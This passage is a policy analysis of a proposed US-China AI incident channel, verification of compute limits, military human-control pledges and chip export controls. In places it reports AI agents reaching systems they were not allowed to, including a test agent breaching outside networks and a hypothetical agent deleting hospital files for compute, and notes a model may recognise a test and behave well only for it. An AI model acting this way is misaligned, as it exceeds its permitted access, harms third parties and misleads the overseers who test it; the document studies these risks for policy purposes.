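| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | The developer of the model | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
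| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US federal law of 2022 on critical infrastructure | The operator of the affected system | Major cyber incidents | 72 hours, once the final rules apply |

The Chinese deadlines are far shorter, but they apply to the victim, while California's apply to the company whose model did the damage. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials could hear about it within an hour, but the developer might have 15 days to tell a state emergency office in California. That office may forward the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own test. A 15-day limit starting that day would have run until 4 August, more than three weeks after the break-in.

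Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that a hotline is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. The usual model for such a hotline is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, through which Washington and Moscow exchange arms control notices. But while a government knows when it is about to launch a missile, only the company may know what an AI agent has done. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped on both sides, but would start building the channel now because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. Washington could build the channel and regulate reporting at the same time. A federal rule might require developers to report within a few hours that an agent had reached a system it was not supposed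 to, even if they didn't yet know why.

The two governments would then need a threshold for which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh of the think tank IAPS would count only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Scott Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

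These thresholds would treat real cases differently. If the health data portal that an OpenAI agent breached this year had been Chinese rather than Australian, Triolo's trigger would have covered it, but Elmgren and Koh's definition probably would not. A low threshold gives officials practice and can help them catch an intrusion before it does harm. It also means more messages, and because each one embarrasses somebody, officials may start looking for reasons not to send them. One compromise would be to send a routine notice within a few days for any unauthorised access, and an urgent message within the hour for anything that threatens lives or touches a military network.

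A warning line between the two governments needs someone to answer it at each end. For the American end, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the US side of the nuclear notification line, supported by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Their Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who can read a technical log. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* shows why neither government has found this easy. It lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. None is clearly in charge of testing models or of diplomacy about their risks, and responsibility in China is just as scattered.

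The message itself can be short. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, over which one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A useful first message might also include:

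- when the incident began and which network addresses it came from
- what the AI system seems to be doing, and whether anyone can stop it
- what the other side can do at once, such as blocking an address or cancelling a password
- when the next update will come

Elmgren and Koh would not let the line be used to assign blame or share intelligence. This is sensible, because a duty officer can report an address overnight but can't decide whom to accuse.

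Elmgren and Koh point out that calls on the US-China leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence line require 48 hours' notice. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

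An AI channel could partly get around this by separating the acknowledgement of a message from the reply. Both leaders would authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm that a message had arrived, pass it to engineers and promise another message within, say, two hours. This would commit Beijing to nothing. It is uncertain whether a Chinese officer would dare to send even that much in a crisis, and only regular drills could show it. The White House had not disclosed any response times when it confirmed the channel, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026).

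In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They want industry representatives in its working groups. The review matters because the first message about an incident will often be wrong, and the other side could take an uncorrected mistake for a lie.

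### A hospital loses its computers

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Hangzhou while looking for spare computing power. Nobody has ordered an attack, but the agent deletes some files to make room. The hospital loses its patient records and laboratory orders, and the staff switch to paper.

| Time since the outage | What the hospital and Beijing know | What the company and Washington know |
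|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The systems are down, perhaps because of a fault | The company sees a busy test; Washington knows nothing |
| 4 hours | Commands came from rented servers abroad, too fast for a person typing | No change unless an engineer checks the logs |
| 8 hours | An AI agent is the likely culprit, but a company, a criminal gang or an army could be behind it | Washington receives a question from Beijing and asks the developers |
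| 12 hours | Washington says it was an accident and lists the affected addresses | One developer has matched the addresses and stopped its agent |

These times are invented, and they are optimistic on the American side, since OpenAI took nine days in July. But the order of events is realistic, so the first message would probably be a question from the victim's government rather than a warning from the government responsible. The channel should therefore let one side ask "Is this yours?" without accusing the other, and should require the other to ask its companies quickly.

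A message could help doctors restore the system sooner and protect a second hospital that the agent had entered but not yet damaged, though it could not have prevented the outage. The message could also stop the Chinese side from retaliating. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might mistake the response for an attack. In the hospital case, officials in Beijing would suspect the United States for about four hours without an answer, and a bad decision is most likely during that time.

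If an American AI agent entered Chinese systems by accident, Beijing might not believe Washington's explanation, since a real attacker would also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Stopping the agent would prove that the Americans can control it, which is as consistent with a deliberate attack as with an accident. A list of every Chinese system the agent had entered, including those that Chinese investigators had not found, would be more persuasive, because an attacker would want to keep its access to the undiscovered ones.

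Both sides would hesitate to exchange such a list. The company would worry about lawsuits and about its logs revealing what its unreleased model could do. Washington might not want to describe the software flaw the agent had used, since others could exploit it before anyone fixed it. Chinese rules have required software makers since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American security researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies can use those reports. Beijing would be admitting that a hospital had weak defences, and might reveal how its monitors had traced the agent. Most of this can be left out of the first message, because the hospital needs to know which connection to block and can block it without knowing how the agent got in.

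The case is harder with the countries reversed. If an unknown person ran Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on rented servers and it disabled a hospital in Ohio, Moonshot would have no logs. Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing, and Washington couldn't tell this from a refusal to help. An incident channel works best for closed models whose developers keep records, so American companies would have more to disclose through it than Chinese ones.

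### Comparing tests without handing over the answers

Trump has sounded less keen than Bessent on exchanging test methods with China. In September he told reporters he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up an AI safety channel*. The two positions are compatible only if officials can discuss how to test a model without revealing what their own models can do.

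Testing methods are worth discussing because two laboratories can often report different results for the same model. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 10 per cent. A laboratory that allows ten attempts, and counts any success, reports 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An official who saw only these two figures might think that one country had a far more dangerous model.

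| Could share | Would keep back |
|---|---|
| How many attempts an agent gets and which tools it may use | The prompts that bring out its strongest abilities |
| How to seal off a test network and check that it is sealed | The layout of a company's own network |
| Which kinds of biological misuse a test covers | The questions and their correct answers |
| Results on published open-weight models | Results on unreleased models |

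Sealing off test networks is probably the best subject to begin with. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed at this in 2026, and a company would lose no commercial advantage by explaining how to do it properly. Sharing biology tests needs more care, because if a test concentrates on one laboratory step, a reader can infer that experts consider that step the difficult one.

Published models also give both sides something neutral to work on. American and Chinese testers could each examine the same open-weight model with their own methods and compare the scores, without showing each other their best systems. A large difference would mean that one team had missed something. Their methods already seem close. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had the impression that the results were similar to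 his company's, though this was not a measured comparison.

The exchange could still fail for political reasons. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing ways of evaluating models and reporting incidents, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. It might help to borrow risk categories from a third party. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, suggests those of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and systemic risks. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because they think the 2024 Geneva session went wrong when the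 Americans sent specialists and the Chinese sent diplomats.

### What "a human involved" could mean

A government could keep the promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to involve a human in major military decisions, in very different ways.

| What a person approves | What the machine can still decide | What speed does to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | Targets and timing, perhaps for days | Very little, because the person decides before the fighting starts |
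| A type of target in a set area and period | Which objects in that area to attack | The situation may change before the period ends |
| Each target | When and how to strike it | Hundreds of targets a day leave little time for each |
| Each strike | Nothing about the use of force | Often impossible in defence |

RealClearWire's opinion article *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) suggests that, before any operation, the president should sign an "AI Finding" for every system used in lethal targeting, much as presidents already sign findings for covert operations. This would make one elected person responsible for the choice of system, but it wouldn't require anyone to be watching when the system picked a target.

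Speed is the main reason the stricter versions are hard to keep. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away will hit a ship in about 43 seconds. Navies have automatic defences for this reason, and neither government will give them up. In an air campaign, an officer who has to review 300 proposed targets in a 12-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough time to spot an obvious mistake, but not to question the intelligence behind the proposal.

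Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn of a similar danger for national leaders in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, because existing AI systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm them with information. In both cases, AI would largely determine the decision even though a human had approved every step.

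The two armed forces also start from different definitions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each target. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, China listed features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. A drone that chose its own targets might pass that test if someone could switch it off. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

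A narrower promise may be more useful. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes similar red lines around nuclear weapons and their command systems, with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also backs agreed red lines. The objection that human approval takes too long is much weaker here, because a government starting a cyberattack, unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, chooses the timing and can usually wait for a person to approve it.

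Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has urged Trump to hand nuclear issues to working-level experts, who could discuss how each side uses AI in nuclear operations. Liao thinks both sides lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Officers from the two countries could write some of these scenarios together without revealing any real plans.

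### Too little, or too much?

The incident channel would not have prevented any of the 2026 accidents and would not make any model safer. Al-Sayed adds that talks between governments can draw attention away from the companies whose failures caused the problem. A president could announce a hotline and feel less pressure to regulate. The criticism is fair as of early December, because the channel has no known office, definition or drill.

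Crisis lines have a mixed record, but a working channel could still be useful. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites reports that General Mark Milley used the defence line in 2020 to reassure a Chinese counterpart who feared an American attack. Most such calls are secret, so nobody outside government can count the successes. The unanswered calls came during disputes in which Beijing was angry and may have used silence to show it. A government would have a better reason to answer if one of its hospitals had just lost power.

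The worry about secrets applies more to tests than to warnings, since a message about a network address reveals little. Still, Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Some of that information would have to stay out of the channel permanently, because neither government will explain how it watches the other's networks, even to prove that it is telling the truth.

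R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* objects instead to where the talks might lead. The free-market think tank accepts crisis channels but fears that talks will drift towards enforceable limits on American companies, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. Some supporters do want the talks to go further. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* wants a working group that starts with information each side loses little by sharing and builds up to real cooperation, and Ruhl suggested that each country might eventually notify the other of major training runs. But officials would have to agree to each addition separately. Notice of a training run would also put a company at a much greater disadvantage than an accident report would, because a rival government would learn about a model before it existed.

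## Could each side check that the other keeps its word?

An incident channel can still be useful if one side sometimes cheats, but a limit on development probably can't, and the United States and China each suspect the other of being willing to cheat. How well either side could check depends on what they promise, because breaking some promises would require a very large building, while breaking others would leave almost no evidence.

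### The evidence each promise leaves

| Promise | Evidence | What the evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Chips, buildings, electricity use, records of the run | Smaller runs that use better methods |
| Tests before release | Results, and proof of which model the testers saw | Use inside the company before release |
| A pause in frontier training | Chips that are switched off or doing only permitted work | Research on a few chips |
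| A waiting period before a new model helps with research | Records of what staff ask the model to do | Copies running on chips that inspectors don't know about |

The idea of checking a limit on the size of training runs goes back at least to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He pointed out that inspectors who could reconstruct a training run could also check other things, such as whether the data included code for cyberattacks.

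Any frontier training at all would break a pause, but inspectors would still have to tell training apart from inference, which is the use of existing models to answer customers' requests. Data centres would continue inference during a pause, and it runs on the same chips as training.

With tests before release, a different problem is proving that the released model is the one the testers saw. This is easy for open-weight models, because the testers could publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloaded the model could recalculate the hash and compare. Moonshot's open-weight releases would therefore be easier to check than OpenAI's closed models, which stay on the company's servers. In either case, a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test and behaved well for it.

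*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND think tank and others, adds that confirming compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule is any good. Inspectors might prove that a model used fewer operations than the limit even if nobody knew whether models of that size were safe.

### How big a secret could be

One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need about 320,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the electricity demand of a 10,000-chip site at about 10 megawatts (MW).

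| Operations in the run | H100-class chips needed for 90 days | Electricity | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Very probably |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably, unless the owner hid it well |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |

The largest of these runs would use about as much electricity as a quarter of a million American homes. It would need a large grid connection or its own power station, as well as deliveries of many chips and equipment to cool them. The 10²⁵ run would use about as much power as an ordinary industrial customer.

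Analysts looking at satellite pictures mainly search for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, calculate that 10,000 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building this small stands out. The cooling equipment for a tenth as many chips looks like a supermarket's.

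Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, which included very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined state may also hide more than the table suggests. They say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A 320,000-chip site is well above that range, but a cheater willing to spend a year on the training run could manage with about 79,000 chips, which is within it.

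Electricity records are of limited help. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 MW, and aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power day and night. The records narrow a search, but only if the other country's power companies hand them over.

The level of the limit therefore matters a great deal. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed give a number. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and the strictest above 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI wrote the strictest, a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. Satellites could help to police a limit of 10²⁷, but probably not one of 10²⁵. The MIRI draft would depend on knowing where nearly all the chips are, and it would require monitoring groups as small as 16 H100s.

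Training a model of a given ability gets harder to detect each year, because better methods reduce the compute it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut that compute by two-thirds annually. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years, or 12,000 chips running for 90 days. After four years it would take 4,000 chips for the same period, which satellites would probably miss. Better chips have a similar effect, because the same training run fits in a smaller building.

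The two governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but at this rate, in a little over three years the limit would be too small for satellites to detect. An agreement on training size would therefore help for a few years, but would then need something else to support it.

### Counting the chips and checking their work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much the suspected country has to allow. Satellites and informants can be used without its permission, but visits to data centres and chip factories require it, and some methods also need special hardware. The table compares the main methods on roughly the same basis.

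| Method | What the other side must allow | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | In use, but weak below about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Access to power companies' data | Usable, but other industries look similar |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Nothing, though legal protection helps | Ready, with unpredictable results |
| Counting new chips | Checks at a few manufacturers | Feasible soon; older chips are harder |
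| Visits to data centres | Entry | Ready once both governments agree |
| Re-running recorded work | Records and monitoring devices | Small pilots |
| Features built into chips | Use of chips whose maker both sides trust | Partly on sale, but vulnerable to a state |

Chip counting works because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. They would also need access to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which might be harder to get.

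Chips already sold are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which counted 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but its survey of large sites had located the buildings for only 15 per cent. After more tracing, about a million chips might still be unaccounted for. They are probably scattered, and nobody has shown that a large secret cluster exists. But if someone gathered a million H100-class chips in one place, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days.

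Once inspectors know where the chips are, they don't have to examine them all. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and the company keeps a record of the whole training process. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the snapshots match a declared run. Suppose a country has declared 5 million chips and secretly uses 320,000 of them for a banned run. Fifty random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those 320,000. If the run used only 3,200 chips, inspectors would need about 4,700 checks for a 95 per cent chance, which is more work but possible. Random sampling can catch fairly small runs that satellites would miss, as long as the runs take place on declared chips and nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

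Newer designs try to avoid relying on the chip to report honestly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also from MIRI, describes a system that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data going between the chips.
2. The company commits to those records before it knows which ones inspectors will pick, so it can't rewrite them afterwards.
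3. Inspectors choose a few records at random.
4. A separate computer with no outside connection repeats that work and compares the results.

One obstacle was that AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so a cheater could blame the chips for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traced the differences to rounding and showed that software can predict and reproduce them. This makes a mismatch much better evidence of a false record, but the result is about inference, not training. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists proof of the amount of compute used in a training run as a subject for future research.

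Features inside the chip could in theory show the most. Some chips already on sale can prove that nobody has changed the software they run. But the proof depends on secret keys that the chip's designer controls, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia and Washington would have to trust Huawei. According to the workshop summary, these features also give little protection against someone who can open up the machine, and don't yet suit the largest models. Mathematical proofs of what a computer has done would remove the need to trust the chip's designer. Producing one has usually taken vastly more computing than the work itself, but researchers have been closing that gap quickly.

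Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector standing in a data centre can see that the power is off without needing a cryptographic proof. Switching off the chips and having an inspector confirm it is the most reliable check on a pause, but also the most expensive, because chips that are off can't serve customers.

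Informants are the best chance of finding a site that satellites and factory records have missed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding them on the model of the US financial regulator, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for an informant's family. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would take a far greater risk than an American who spoke to a newspaper, so Beijing might expect to learn more about American cheating than Washington would about Chinese cheating.

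In a July 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues are hopeful about combining these methods. They count six fairly independent layers, including two that use devices attached to chips and three that rely on people. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the technical layers until much more engineering is done. The May 2026 workshop also concluded that many of the methods were not ready for use at scale.

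### What an inspection would give away

A frontier model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and an inspector who copied them would have the product of a very expensive training run. The same building holds the company's methods and its customers' requests, and may also hold work for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Either government might decide that the secrets it could lose through inspections outweigh what it would learn from them.

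Engineers try to solve this problem by deciding in advance what information may leave the data centre. The two sides would agree on a claim, such as "these chips did only inference this month", and the monitoring system would report whether the evidence supported it without revealing the model or the data. The monitoring device itself would then raise suspicion, since one that Americans install in a Chinese data centre could contain a transmitter. Researchers propose publishing the design so that each side can check it for transmitters, or relying on very simple parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from Oxford, describes a gateway that uses passive splitters in fibre-optic cables and contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

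A power meter reveals much less, because it records how hard the chips are working and little about the model. Both governments would find it easier to accept, but inspectors would also learn less from it. Some trade-off like this seems unavoidable with any device.

Each government could instead inspect its own companies and tell the other what it found. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this job in the United States. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator stays involved while a company trains a model. Domestic inspection would protect secrets and could start sooner. But Washington would have to trust reports from China's regulator, which are little more reliable than the Chinese government's own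 assurances.

### Research and internal use

A promise to stop improving training methods would be much harder to check than a limit on data centres. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and a single server holds eight. These techniques took about 10²¹ operations or less, which eight chips could finish in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

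The other half took more, and techniques that work in a small experiment often disappoint in a large one, so a secret project would at some point have to try its ideas on many chips. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code run on the large declared clusters and reject any method that nobody had disclosed. A cheater could still invent a method in secret but could not legally use it at full scale.

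People are the other source of evidence. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough to interview. His list of 28 possible checks also includes resident auditors and AI systems that read a company's code for banned research. He warns that governments could misuse some of these checks for surveillance or repression. A security service could misuse compulsory monitoring of scientists in this way.

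Far fewer people could reveal a secret laboratory if AI models did the research. Such a laboratory needs both experts and chips today, but it would then need only the chips and a copy of a good enough model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. An agreement reached before AI can do most AI research would be easier to check than one reached afterwards.

The internal use of models, which Amodei's waiting period would restrict, has a similar problem. From outside the building, a model designing its successor looks the same as one writing software for a bank. Inspectors would need classifiers to screen staff's requests and the model's answers, and staff might disguise their requests. The classifiers would also have to cover nearly every cluster that could run the model, since inference takes far fewer chips than training.

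Even the US government can see little of this inside American companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found that companies don't have to disclose most of what they know about automating AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A waiting period could work as US law long before it could work as a promise to China, because a US regulator can demand documents and punish companies that lie.

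### Finding out in time

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much time there would be. In the model, both countries pause when the leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed at once, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader plenty of time to notice and restart. But the model assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed two years into the pause, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

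As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find a violation sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost about 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The pause would last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not be sustained even at the start if it cost twice as much.

Gan assumed the lead, the growth in compute and the value each country puts on winning, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The mechanism is plausible, and it matters for long pauses such as the five-year one the AI Futures Project has proposed. It also gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as chip use, because slower growth in compute would leave more time to respond. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up but not the secrets it might expose, so governments might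 find an agreement less attractive than it looks in the model.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

Optimists and sceptics are mostly arguing about equipment that nobody has built or attacked at full scale, though two pilots have begun work on it. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that re-runs recorded work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its partner Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring devices to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute's own team will attack the devices, using methods it chooses without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the results even if the devices fail. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives the project 18 months and says it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

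A run of 10²⁷ operations would need 20,000 times as many chips as the sixteen, and some errors matter more on a large site. Lucid Computing aims to use power draw to estimate a site's compute to within 10 per cent. At a site with 320,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could hide the work of 32,000, enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its devices can't detect undeclared chips.

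The next useful step would be a trial on about 1,000 chips with American and Chinese teams of attackers. The owner would run a mixture of declared and undeclared jobs, and both teams would count how many undeclared jobs the system caught and how often it raised a false alarm. A university in a third country could host the trial, so no company or government would have to open a sensitive site. A demonstration version of the Oxford gateway would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. There is some interest on both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published on 24 November, calls for further testing and for research on methods that both countries can trust.

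A different trial could test whether hidden sites can be found. A government could give a referee a list of its own data centres, including some the public doesn't know about, and ask a team of analysts to find them with satellites and commercial records. The size of the largest site the analysts missed would show how low a limit could be set. If they found everything above 10 MW, a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run might be worth negotiating. If they missed a 100 MW site, even a limit of 10²⁷ would be doubtful, because the site's owner could finish a run of that size in about ten months.

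## Do chip controls give leverage or block agreement?

If the two countries agreed to limit AI training, American inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centres to check compliance while their own government tried to keep the best chips out of those centres. Supporters of chip controls say Beijing will bargain only if Washington has something it wants. Critics say the controls have convinced Beijing that American worries about safety are a pretext for holding China back. Washington has already traded away parts of the controls, but for rare earths rather than anything related to AI safety.

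### From buying chips to renting them

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the first rules in October 2022. The rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and in October 2023 the department changed the limits to cover those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to restrict China's purchases of such chips and its ability to make chips critical for military advantage.

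In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and to more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule also covered more goods made outside the United States.

Trump relaxed the controls a year later by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before its best. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence. Since January 2026 they have judged each application separately, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A seller has to show that:

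- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips

Chip sales to China are capped at half the number sold to American customers, and the chips face a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026).

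Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The department acted to restrict this on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping chips.

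A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or H200s. At the speed an H100 reaches in a large training run, 760 of them would need more than a year for a run of 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese developer cannot train a frontier model below the limit. If it rented from several data centres and they shared the work, the rule would count them together.

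The rule also applies to chips already in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

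The department claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although its rules did not expressly prohibit it. A Chinese company that based its plans on the old rules may now doubt that an American concession would mean what it appeared to.

### Chips that Washington allows and Beijing holds back

H200 imports stayed small after the January decision, which suggests that China did not badly want the chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

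Beijing caused much of the delay. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At the speeds used above, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October, for the whole family of chips that includes the H200. At $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have overestimated it. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

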